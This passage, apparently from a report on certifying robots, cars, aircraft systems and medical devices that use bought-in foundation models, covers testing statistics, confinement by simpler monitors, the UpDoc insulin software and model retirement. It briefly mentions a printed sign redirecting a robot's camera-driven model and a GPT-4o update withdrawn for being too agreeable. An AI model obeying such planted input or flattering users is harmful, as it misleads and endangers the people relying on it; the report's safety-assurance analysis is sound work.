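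Authorities can ask the manufacturer for source code as part of its technical documentation if they need it to check compliance. But the regulation defines source code as something written in a programming language and understandable to humans. Model weights do not fit that definition, so an inspector could read the code around the model without learning why the model moved a robot's arm.

Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists six categories that always need assessment by an outside body. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and another is machines with such a system built in.

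As long as the scanner and controller provide the safety function, the packing model falls into neither category, whether or not it keeps learning.

A bought-in vision model that stops the arm when it sees a person is harder to classify, because it does perform a safety function. If it keeps learning in use, outside assessment is compulsory. If the manufacturer has frozen it, the answer depends on whether it counts as "self-evolving", a term the regulation does not define. It probably does not, because the text better fits a system that goes on changing after sale. The regulation's safety requirements support this reading, since they require manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after it reaches the market. The preamble supports a broader reading, because it justifies outside assessment partly by the opacity of such systems and their dependence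 on data, and a frozen model is just as opaque.

The manufacturer may still need an outside assessment. Devices that detect people and are sold separately belong to another listed group, whose manufacturers can assess their own products only if official standards cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no such standard under the Regulation yet addresses AI. A frozen person detector sold as a separate device would still need outside assessment, while a robot maker that built the same detector into its own robot could perhaps assess it alone. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds. The Commission could close the gap by adding a category, and one of the permitted grounds for doing so is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology.

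An EU law in force since 27 July 2026 also moves the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, reports that the Commission must add them by 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that where no official standard exists, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A cell builder is not obliged to follow TR 5469, but would have trouble explaining why it ignored it.

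### Checking a bought-in model for security

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, including free and open-source software, so that these do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains it.

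For downloaded weights, the manufacturer could check that the file came from the developer unaltered and that loading it cannot run hidden code. It could also test whether a printed sign in front of the camera can redirect the robot. But the duty concerns security, so a model can pass all these checks and the robot can still injure someone by dropping a crate. The Act's treatment of a hosted model is less clear. Remote processing counts as part of the product only if the manufacturer designed the software or had it developed under its responsibility, and another company's general-purpose service is unlikely to fit that description.

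### Humanoids and other robots that balance

Most industrial robots have a simple safe state in which the controller cuts the power and brakes hold the arm still, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still.

Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots in factories. According to a proposal for a new standard published by MTA, a British manufacturing association, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not apply in industry. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft. Novanta, a robotics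 supplier that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028. Another project, ISO 25874, would set common requirements for industrial robots and for service robots, which people of any age may encounter. It was at an earlier stage in January 2026.

Balance also affects how TR 5469 classifies a foundation model. The model in the packing cell can stay at level C because the arm stops safely without it. A humanoid has to keep balancing while it stops, so whatever software keeps it upright is part of the safety function. If a conventional controller does this, the foundation model can stay at level C. If the foundation model controls the legs, it moves to level A1, where a buyer needs the most evidence from the developer. Gemini Robotics 2 can control a humanoid's whole body, so its buyer would have to ask Google DeepMind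 which software keeps the robot standing during an emergency stop.

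## Testing and confining a model without the developer's evidence

An integrator that gets little evidence from the model's developer can still test the model from outside and confine it, which means designing the product so that a wrong model output cannot by itself cause harm. Outside testing supports only modest claims about how rarely the model fails, but confinement can support much stronger claims about the product if something simpler than the model can detect and block dangerous outputs.

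### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of one safe answer is 1 − p, so the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

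After n trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A model that fails more often would pass the same test less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 300 safe answers, for example, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

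The same rule works for equipment that runs continuously, with hours in place of trials. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the numbers for the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. Strictly, these levels apply to complete safety functions, and the standard sets no numerical target for software alone.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed | Time for one unit |
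|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure in 10 demands (SIL 1) | 30 demands | Depends on the length of each test |
| Under 1 failure in 10,000 demands (SIL 4) | 30,000 demands | Depends on the length of each test |
| Under 1 failure in 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| Under 1 failure in 10 million hours (SIL 3) | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |

A fleet of 1,000 units could collect the 30 million hours in about three and a half years, but only if nobody changed the software in that time.

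Two papers from 1993 made this limit widely known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would run for 114 years before one failed. Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem, because the remaining bugs appear more and more rarely.

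*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar result by another method. If an observer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only 50%. To justify a much stronger claim, the observer needs good reasons for confidence before testing begins, such as evidence from the program's design. For a foundation model, the developer holds most of that information.

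Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in a short article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the dependability that can be claimed depends on the system and the testing budget. They added that faster computers had made long tests cheaper, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results could be trusted.

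Language models fit that description well. An integrator can question thousands of copies at once, but somebody has to judge the answers. To show that the insulin app from the section on medical devices gives an unsafe dose less than once in 100,000 answers, its maker would need 300,000 answers with no unsafe dose. A clinician who spent one minute checking each answer would need 5,000 hours.

Testers can sometimes use fewer runs by concentrating on the inputs that cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) created about 100,000 variants of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the question contained the fraction 2/7. The team tested such values more often, then weighted each result by the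 input's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test. This cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156.

The method requires a list of possible inputs and their frequencies, which is easy to write for a maths template but not for patients' questions. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to measure. Their results therefore do not show how well the method works for the rarest failures, which matter most in a certified product.

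### Assumptions that a foundation model strains

The 3/n bound holds only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as in real use. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurs in the test records but occurs now and then in the new product, the software will fail repeatedly despite having no recorded failures in testing.

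With a language model, the proportions of different kinds of question are hard to know and greatly affect the failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine questions in ten resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the weighted average failure rate is about 13%, but it rises to about 41% if those proportions are reversed. Zhao also cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt format moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, another old model, by up to 76 percentage points.

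An integrator can correct for a known mismatch between the mix of test cases and the mix expected in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes dividing the test cases into classes and re-weighting the results by how often each class should occur in use. This requires a good estimate of those frequencies and at least some tests in every class.

Sets of deliberately hard test cases are good for finding faults but do not measure how often a product will fail. In a calculation Zhao gives, removing 100 faults that each appear once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents ten times as many.

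Trials must also be independent, and answers within a conversation with a language model often aren't, because an early misunderstanding can spoil every later answer. Suppose a tester collects 2,000 safe answers from 100 conversations of 20 answers each. If the answers were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.15%. If each conversation goes either entirely right or entirely wrong, the tester has only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. The integrator can keep the trials independent by counting each conversation as one trial and starting each from a blank history.

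Ladkin's conditions also require the tester to notice every failure. If reviewers miss half of the dangerous answers, n trials with no observed failures support a bound of only about 6/n. Zhao notes that people in one study overlooked some wrong answers, particularly to difficult questions, and that language models used as judges can favour long answers or their own.

The bound applies only to the version of the model that was tested, with the same instructions, filters and settings. If the developer of a hosted model changes it, the earlier tests lose much of their value.

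Even with these weaknesses, outside testing can reveal things the developer does not know. Ladkin describes a software supplier that had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and had assured assessors that its product had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

### Why aviation does not ask for a software failure rate

Aviation regulators avoid these difficulties by not asking for a failure probability for software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the best-known target for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, excludes software faults. For software, regulators rely on the design assurance levels instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the industry standard's explanation that the available methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which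 confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends statistical testing, although it says that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini criticised the aviation approach because good development practice does not prove that a program meets its reliability target. For an integrator of a foundation model, its more immediate drawback is that even a million correct answers in testing do not automatically replace the developer's missing records.

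### Letting something simpler decide

Confinement reduces how much the integrator has to prove about the model. The model converses or makes proposals, and a simpler component that engineers can fully check determines what happens. *GURU* (2026) traces one version of this idea to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a decision module switches control to a verified fallback whenever the system nears its safe limits.

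About 3,000 failure-free trials can support the claim that a model proposes a dangerous action at most once in 1,000 times. If a checker misses one in 10,000 of those dangerous proposals, the product will carry out a dangerous action at most once in ten million times. This assumes that the checker is no more likely to miss a dangerous proposal on the inputs that confuse the model. A fixed upper limit on a dose meets that assumption because it blocks every dose above the limit, whatever the patient said.

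A second AI model is a much weaker checker. According to Littlewood and Strigini, separately written programs for the same task fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Two language models could also have overlapping training data, and an integrator that cannot see either dataset has no way to check for this.

### ASIL decomposition in cars

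Under ISO 26262, carmakers can confine a model through ASIL decomposition, which splits one safety requirement between redundant elements. Each element must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and the elements must be independent. A requirement at ASIL D, the strictest level, can become two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM (quality management), for which the company's normal quality procedures are enough.

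The split into D and QM suits a bought-in model best. Suppose a language model turns the driver's spoken requests into speed changes, and the car must never exceed the speed set by the driver. A conventional speed limiter takes on the requirement at level D, and the model is rated QM. The carmaker then does not need the developer's training records for this requirement, but it must build the limiter to the same standard as if the model did not exist.

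The carmaker must also show freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and break a safety requirement. A model that shares a computer with the limiter could overwrite the limiter's memory, use so much processor time that the limiter reacts late, or send it corrupted data. Engineers prevent this by protecting the limiter's memory, reserving processor time for it and checking the messages it receives, none of which requires knowing how the model was trained.

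Independence is a stricter condition because it also covers causes that affect both elements at once. If a driving model and its collision checker use the same camera, glare from low sun can make both fail. The checker needs a separate sensor, such as radar, which adds to the cost of the car.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

In aviation, confinement takes the form of run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a function during flight and switches to a safe alternative when necessary. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM, sets out an architecture for run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. ASTM intends it for functions without design assurance, including commercial off-the-shelf ones that their suppliers did not develop to traditional aerospace standards, a description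 that closely fits foundation models.

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues with contributors from the FAA and Boeing, reports that an earlier version of the standard applied to unmanned aircraft. The 2021 title refers to aircraft systems in general. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), Collins Aerospace accepts that a learned component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the architecture to keep these from affecting safety.

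Suppose a model chooses the route of a delivery drone that must not fly over a school. The drone travels at 20 metres per second, the monitor and switch together need half a second, and the fallback needs 30 metres to stop the drone. The monitor must therefore act at least 40 metres before the boundary. This distance does not depend on the model's training, accuracy or response time.

The parts around the model have to supply the evidence it lacks. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement in which the monitor must meet level A, the strictest assurance level, while the complex function it watches needs only level C. The same split can apply to a backup that takes over from an AI function. Level C still has many objectives, so confining the model does not automatically exempt it from aviation's rules.

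Fenn and colleagues also note that checking whether an output lies within a permitted range may not show whether it is safe in the circumstances, and that a monitor that can judge this is harder to verify. *GURU* warns that the model's own confidence score, which engineers may be tempted to use instead, becomes less reliable when conditions differ from the training data, just when an independent check is most needed.

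### UpDoc's insulin software

The FDA cleared a product with this kind of structure, UpDoc (K253281), on 23 December 2025. UpDoc is prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it consists of a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients and a cloud application. The cloud application is divided into a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service.

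Patients can speak or type to the agent to report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and whether they took their insulin. The cloud application then calculates the next dose from the clinician's treatment plan, which specifies the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets, how to adjust the dose, and what to do when glucose is too high or too low.

UpDoc's summary of its application, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes further limits. One adjustment can change the dose by at most 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise. The clinician also decides how often the dose may rise, from every three days to every ten. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

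The company did no clinical testing for the application. It submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The FDA accepted this because it found UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin calculator that patients operate with a keypad. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) database entry classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator.

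The application included no trial, but Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) links the product to a randomised trial at Stanford, completed in 2022, of a voice assistant for managing insulin prescriptions. That trial predates the cleared version, so its results do not show how well UpDoc's current conversational software understands patients.

Neither of the public FDA documents mentions a language model. Innolitics found press reports from January 2024 that UpDoc used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. When UpDoc announced FDA clearance in June 2026, it said its product used language models with patients, but Innolitics could not tell whether this was the version cleared in December. The FDA may have received more detail in confidence, but the public documents don't show which developer's model was involved or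 what evidence that developer supplied.

UpDoc also obtained approval for a predetermined change control plan, which lets it make certain changes without a new application. The FDA's decision summary announces six categories but lists five:

- default values and clinical definitions, such as the normal glucose target and the highest dose a clinician can configure;
- references to newly approved insulin products;
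- additional dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates;
- the user interface, including new languages;
- new ways of entering data, such as other glucose monitors or voice commands.

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and must not alter the core clinical decisions. All tests must pass, imported readings must exactly match values entered by hand, and the software must make no unit conversion errors.

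The list does not include replacing the language model. If UpDoc uses one and wanted to switch models, it would probably have to assess whether it needs a new clearance. The plan does allow new languages, and a model that understands English well may make more mistakes in Mandarin. The fixed dosing logic would not correct those mistakes.

### Wrong facts and low ratings

UpDoc's dosing rule can produce a wrong dose if it receives wrong facts. Innolitics considers wrong facts extracted from a conversation a greater risk than an invented dose. If a patient says "I forgot my insulin last night" and the agent records that the patient took it, the calculator may treat a high reading as a sign that the dose is too low. It would then apply the rule correctly and calculate an increase that the patient does not need.

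The 20% limit restricts the effect of one such error, but repeated errors compound. Four increases of 20% would raise a dose of 20 units to about 41, which could happen in under two weeks if the plan allows an increase every three days. The clinician's maximum dose would eventually stop the rise. Repeated errors are a realistic concern because a model may misunderstand the same accent or phrase every time, much as the models in Kim and colleagues' tests failed repeatedly on the same numbers.

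The lock for unlisted symptoms has the same weakness, since it works only if the agent recognises that the patient has mentioned a symptom. The agent can also make an error when it tells the patient the new dose. The public documents do not explain whether fixed software inserts the number into the agent's reply.

The integrator can reduce these risks without the developer's help. It can take glucose readings directly from a connected meter, show the patient each recorded fact for confirmation and have ordinary code display the dose. It can also measure the remaining extraction errors, since checking whether the agent recorded 115 or 150 is much easier than judging whether a paragraph of medical advice was sound. To show that the agent records a wrong fact in fewer than one in 10,000 reports, the integrator would need to test it on about 30,000 realistic reports with known contents and find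 no errors.

A low safety rating can also hide a hazard. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that carmakers often exclude AI components rated QM from further safety analysis. The team at the chip company Qualcomm studied a hands-free motorway driving feature in which an AI perception system helps decide whether the car is on a suitable road.

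The team's ISO 26262 analysis rated accidental activation as QM, partly because the driver remains responsible for the car. The team then analysed the same feature under ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. In the scenario it considered, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, and the system mistakes the road for the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle, which could cause severe injuries.

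The paper proves less about how large the risk is. It assumes, for the sake of the example, that the remaining risk is unacceptable, and reports no data on how often the error occurs. Its sample target is at most one unwanted event per million kilometres, which would take about three million kilometres of failure-free driving to demonstrate. Still, the example is a sound reason not to end the analysis at a QM rating. A carmaker that uses decomposition to give a bought-in model that rating still has to examine what happens when the model works as designed but is wrong.

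### When the model's judgement is the function

Confinement works when engineers can state in advance which outputs are unacceptable, detect them from data they trust, and give the product a safe alternative to switch to. These conditions fail when people buy the product for a judgement that no simple rule can make.

| Product | What a simple check can enforce | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
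| Insulin software with a fixed calculator | The dose stays within the clinician's limits | What the patient reported |
| Pilot assistant that suggests radio frequencies | The frequency exists in the database | Whether it is the right one for this flight |
| Packing robot | The arm stops when a person comes near | Which object to pick up |
| Car driven by an end-to-end model | The car brakes for objects that separate sensors detect | Whether a child on the pavement is about to run out |
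| Software that flags urgent scans | The scan shows the right part of the body | Whether it shows a bleed |
| Medical adviser that answers in free text | The answer contains no forbidden drug or dose | Whether the advice suits this patient |

In the first three products, the check prevents most of the serious harm, although a wrong fact or object can still cause some. In the last three, much of the danger is in the right-hand column. A rule that could reliably tell whether a scan shows a bleed would make the model unnecessary. Fenn and colleagues similarly conclude that having an AI function work alone may be acceptable where the safety requirements are minimal, but is unlikely to be acceptable where they are moderate or higher.

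Omissions are particularly hard to confine. A monitor can block a dangerous command, but blocking doesn't help when the model fails to give a warning. Fenn and colleagues note that monitoring generally rests on the assumption that losing the function is less serious than a wrong output. That holds for a voice assistant, which can stop answering, but not for a model that keeps a humanoid robot upright.

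A person can sometimes provide the independent judgement instead. Radiologists read scans whether or not triage software has flagged them, so a missed flag delays the diagnosis but does not necessarily prevent it. A driverless car has nobody in that role, so its maker needs evidence about the driving model itself, both from the maker's own tests and from the company that trained the model.

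## When the developer changes or withdraws the model

Evidence about a model, whether from the developer or from the integrator's own tests, applies to only one version. A car or a medical device can stay in use for many years. In that time the developer may change the model without notice, release a successor or withdraw it, or the model may need an urgent repair.

| Event | Who starts it | Who notices | What happens to the approval |
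|---|---|---|---|
| Silent change to a hosted model | The developer or the cloud company running the model, sometimes by accident | Often nobody at first, then users or the integrator's repeated tests | It stays valid on paper, but its evidence no longer describes the product |
| Announced new version | The developer releases it, and the integrator decides whether to adopt it | Everyone | Nothing until the integrator switches, which triggers change control |
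| Retirement of a pinned version | The developer or a reseller | The integrator, if it reads the notice | It stays valid for a product that no longer works |
| Urgent security or safety fix | The developer or the integrator | The integrator, perhaps only afterwards | It depends on what else the fix changes |

An integrator that holds the weights avoids silent changes and forced retirement, but it still has to decide about new versions and urgent fixes.

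### How far behaviour shifts

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would ignore the marks, but a product that passed the output straight to another program could have stopped working.

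Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that an early version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that had merely switched its usual answer from "prime" to "composite" appeared to have lost an ability. This distinction matters less to an integrator than to someone ranking models, because a change in a model's usual answers can break a product as easily as a loss of ability.

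A developer's own tests can miss problems that an update introduces. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model too agreeable. The company's tests before release had looked good.

Pinning a version protects an integrator from a deliberate update, but not from faults in the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The company's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting.

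A host can also alter a model whose weights are public. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compared commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released. In 11 of 31 cases, the service's answers followed a different statistical distribution from those produced with the released weights. Their method compares samples of output without judging whether any answer is right. An integrator could use it on a closed model by saving a large sample of answers at approval and comparing later answers with it. This would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was dangerous.

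A manufacturer can detect a rise in a model's error rate by counting errors only if the errors are fairly common. Suppose a model gets 1% of a manufacturer's test questions wrong, and the manufacturer sends it 1,000 fresh questions of the same kind every night. The manufacturer should expect about ten errors a night, and if it sets an alarm at 20, it will have a false alarm roughly once in 300 nights. A change that doubled the error rate would trigger the alarm on about half of all nights, so the manufacturer would typically find out within a few days. But if a dangerous error became twice as common, going from one answer in 10,000 to two, the expected number per night would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2, and the nightly test would almost certainly miss the change.

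### Retirement dates and product lifetimes

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail.

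| Version | Date in the version's name | Notice | Shutdown | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |

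GPT-4.1 got only three months' notice, and OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the shorter period.

Cars commonly stay on the road for ten to fifteen years, and airliners often fly for 25 or more. At the rates in the table, a car that lasted fifteen years would outlast eight to fifteen successive model versions. A version chosen early in a car's development could be withdrawn before the first customer took delivery.

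OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of a hosted model together with the base model, so fine-tuning doesn't extend the model's life. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service to new jobs on 6 January 2027. An integrator that relied on that service will have to get the same behaviour from a replacement model by other means.

Some OpenAI customers may be able to keep using a retired model through dedicated capacity, but they have to ask the sales team about it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again at some point. That may help researchers, but a manufacturer can't use a preserved model in its product while the model is unavailable.

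Integrators that buy access through another company also have to track that company's withdrawal dates. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its programming assistant would drop Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 September, although Anthropic does not plan to retire that model before February 2027. According to a forum answer on Microsoft Learn (2026), GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and standard deployments on Microsoft's Azure cloud on 31 March. OpenAI's own service will keep it until January 2027.

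A reseller may also replace the model instead of cutting off access to it. Intertwine Systems' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, reported that Azure had scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March. For a certified product, an automatic upgrade may be worse than an outage because it is harder to notice, and the product keeps answering with a model that nobody has tested in it.

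### Planned changes to medical devices

The manufacturer of an FDA-cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a software change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A 2019 FDA discussion paper refers manufacturers to separate guidance on deciding, based on risk, whether a change needs a new 510(k).

A predetermined change control plan, such as UpDoc's, lets the manufacturer decide in advance how it will handle changes to the model. The law firm Sidley (2023), writing about draft guidance, describes three parts: a list of the modifications, stating whether software or a person will implement each; the tests and pass marks for each modification; and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

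Healthcare Dive reports an FDA example involving an intensive-care alarm that warns when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the alarm's model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer updates the labelling and tells users about the change, but doesn't need to make a new submission.

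The alarm's manufacturer chooses the new data and does the retraining. A company that rents a language model can specify the tests, but it can't describe what the developer will change. It could propose a plan that allows any later version into the device if it passes the tests. Such a plan would rely almost entirely on those tests, because the FDA would know very little about the modification itself. Hall Render sees the same tension between plans that require changes to be defined in advance and systems whose changes are hard to define.

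The manufacturer may also be unable to roll back an update. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), guidance from August 2025 calls for update procedures to include real-world monitoring with rollback plans. But a manufacturer can return to the previous version of a hosted model only while the developer still runs it. If the manufacturer switches in the last week before that version is retired, it has at most a week in which it can roll back.

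### Question 24

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA separates changes by source. Arnold & Porter lists the manufacturer's own updates and retraining, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside developer. Question 24 concerns how manufacturers should detect and evaluate those outside updates. Covington reports that the FDA wants views on contractual arrangements and technical controls.

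The options for oversight range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation works when the developer announces a new version that the manufacturer can choose to adopt, but not when the developer changes the model silently, because the manufacturer can't seek authorisation for a change it doesn't know about. Any rule requiring prior authorisation would therefore also have to require version pinning, or at least reliable notice from the developer.

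The FDA suggests using the tests done before sale as a baseline and repeating them after a change. This is sensible as long as the test cases stay secret. A manufacturer that sends the same cases to a hosted model every night gives the developer or cloud company repeated copies of them. If the terms of service allowed the developer to train on that traffic, the next version might score better without being safer for patients.

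Lenz suggests that the quality rules may need updating to deal with drift. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate version pinning and change notification with their model vendor now rather than wait for the FDA.

### Software updates in cars

Under UN Regulation 156, a carmaker must run a software update management system, which an approval authority assesses and certifies for up to three years at a time. Before each update, the carmaker works out whether the update affects any approved system, such as the steering or brakes, and records its reasoning. If it does, the carmaker goes back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one.

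The regulation ties approvals to software through an identification number called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the relevant UN regulation. R157SWIN, for example, identifies the software relevant to the approval of an automated lane-keeping system. The carmaker assigns a new number when a software change leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval records.

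This system suits a driving model that is stored and run on the car. If Wayve supplied new weights to Nissan, Nissan would have to assess them before sending them to customers' cars.

The regulation's software identification number, the RXSWIN, works badly for a hosted model. The regulation defines a software update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version, but when the developer changes a model on its own servers, no package reaches the car, so the RXSWIN would presumably stay the same. That does no harm if the model only chooses music, but if it also turns spoken requests into speed changes, an inspector could read the correct number from a car that no longer behaves as it did at approval. To keep the number reliable, a carmaker should run such a model inside the car or pin the hosted version.

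### Major and minor changes in aviation

European and US rules classify a change to an aircraft's design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or airworthiness, and as major otherwise. In Europe, a company with an approved design organisation can usually approve minor changes itself, but major changes generally need EASA's approval.

EASA's guidance normally treats a change to the code of level A or B software as major. The pilot assistant described earlier was at level D, so replacing its language model might count as minor. The classification mainly determines who approves the change, and the integrator would still need to meet the level D objectives.

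In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA sets out which objectives an applicant must revisit after four kinds of change, and where the applicant can reuse earlier evidence.

| Change | Example | What the applicant must revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A tool approved for one air traffic control centre moves to another | Most data objectives and 12 of the 15 main training objectives |
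| Application | A model that detects aircraft must now detect drones too | Nearly everything |
| Development environment | Engineers retrain with a newer software framework | All 15 main training objectives, but no new data collection |
| Computer in the aircraft | The same model moves to new hardware | Conversion and testing on the new hardware, but almost no training objectives |

EASA's list of changes does not include a new model version from a supplier. The closest entry is a change of development environment, for which EASA expects no new data. Foundation model developers usually change the training data as well as the tools, so an integrator could not justify reusing its old evidence about data.

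The safer reading is that a new version counts as a newly bought model. The integrator would repeat the impact assessment and the functional analysis, and would need documentation of the new version's training. It could keep its own test data, because the flight manual and the pilots' questions would be the same. If the developer documented the new version less fully than the old one, approval could be harder to get even if the new model were better.

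### Substantial modification in EU law

EU product law calls a change a "substantial modification" if it is large enough to require a new assessment of the product. Under the Machinery Regulation, the change must come after the machine reaches the market, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk enough that the machine needs certain kinds of new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety controls. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine.

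Suppose the developer of a hosted model updates it without notice, and the packing robot starts swinging its arm so widely that the cell needs another guard and changes to its safety controls. On a literal reading, the developer has modified the machine by digital means and become its manufacturer. The developer would answer that it changed only its own servers, not the robot. The robot's maker would also struggle to show that the update was unforeseeable if it had built the product on a service known to change.

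The words "foreseen or planned" also help manufacturers. A robot maker that includes model replacement in its original risk assessment, with limits and tests, can argue that a later replacement within those limits is not a substantial modification. Under the AI Act, it also matters whether the original conformity assessment covered the change. The manufacturer thus gets some of the benefit of an FDA change plan, but with less certainty if nobody outside the company has reviewed its plan.

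### Urgent fixes

A dangerous flaw may not leave time for any of these procedures. Under the FDA's guidance on software changes, a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity generally needs no new 510(k) if it has no other effect on the device. Closing an open network port can meet that condition, but retraining a language model rarely does. For example, a model trained to resist requests for lethal doses might also refuse to help a patient who has taken too much insulin.

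The integrator can often act faster outside the model, by blocking a known attack before it reaches the model, restricting the permitted outputs or switching the function off. These measures are easier to test than a new version and leave most of the existing evidence intact. They can be temporary while the developer prepares a permanent fix.

If the developer fixes a hosted model itself, the integrator may find out only afterwards. Both the old and new versions may then be unacceptable for a while, because the old one has a known flaw and nobody has tested the new one in the product. A device that can work without the model is much safer during that time.

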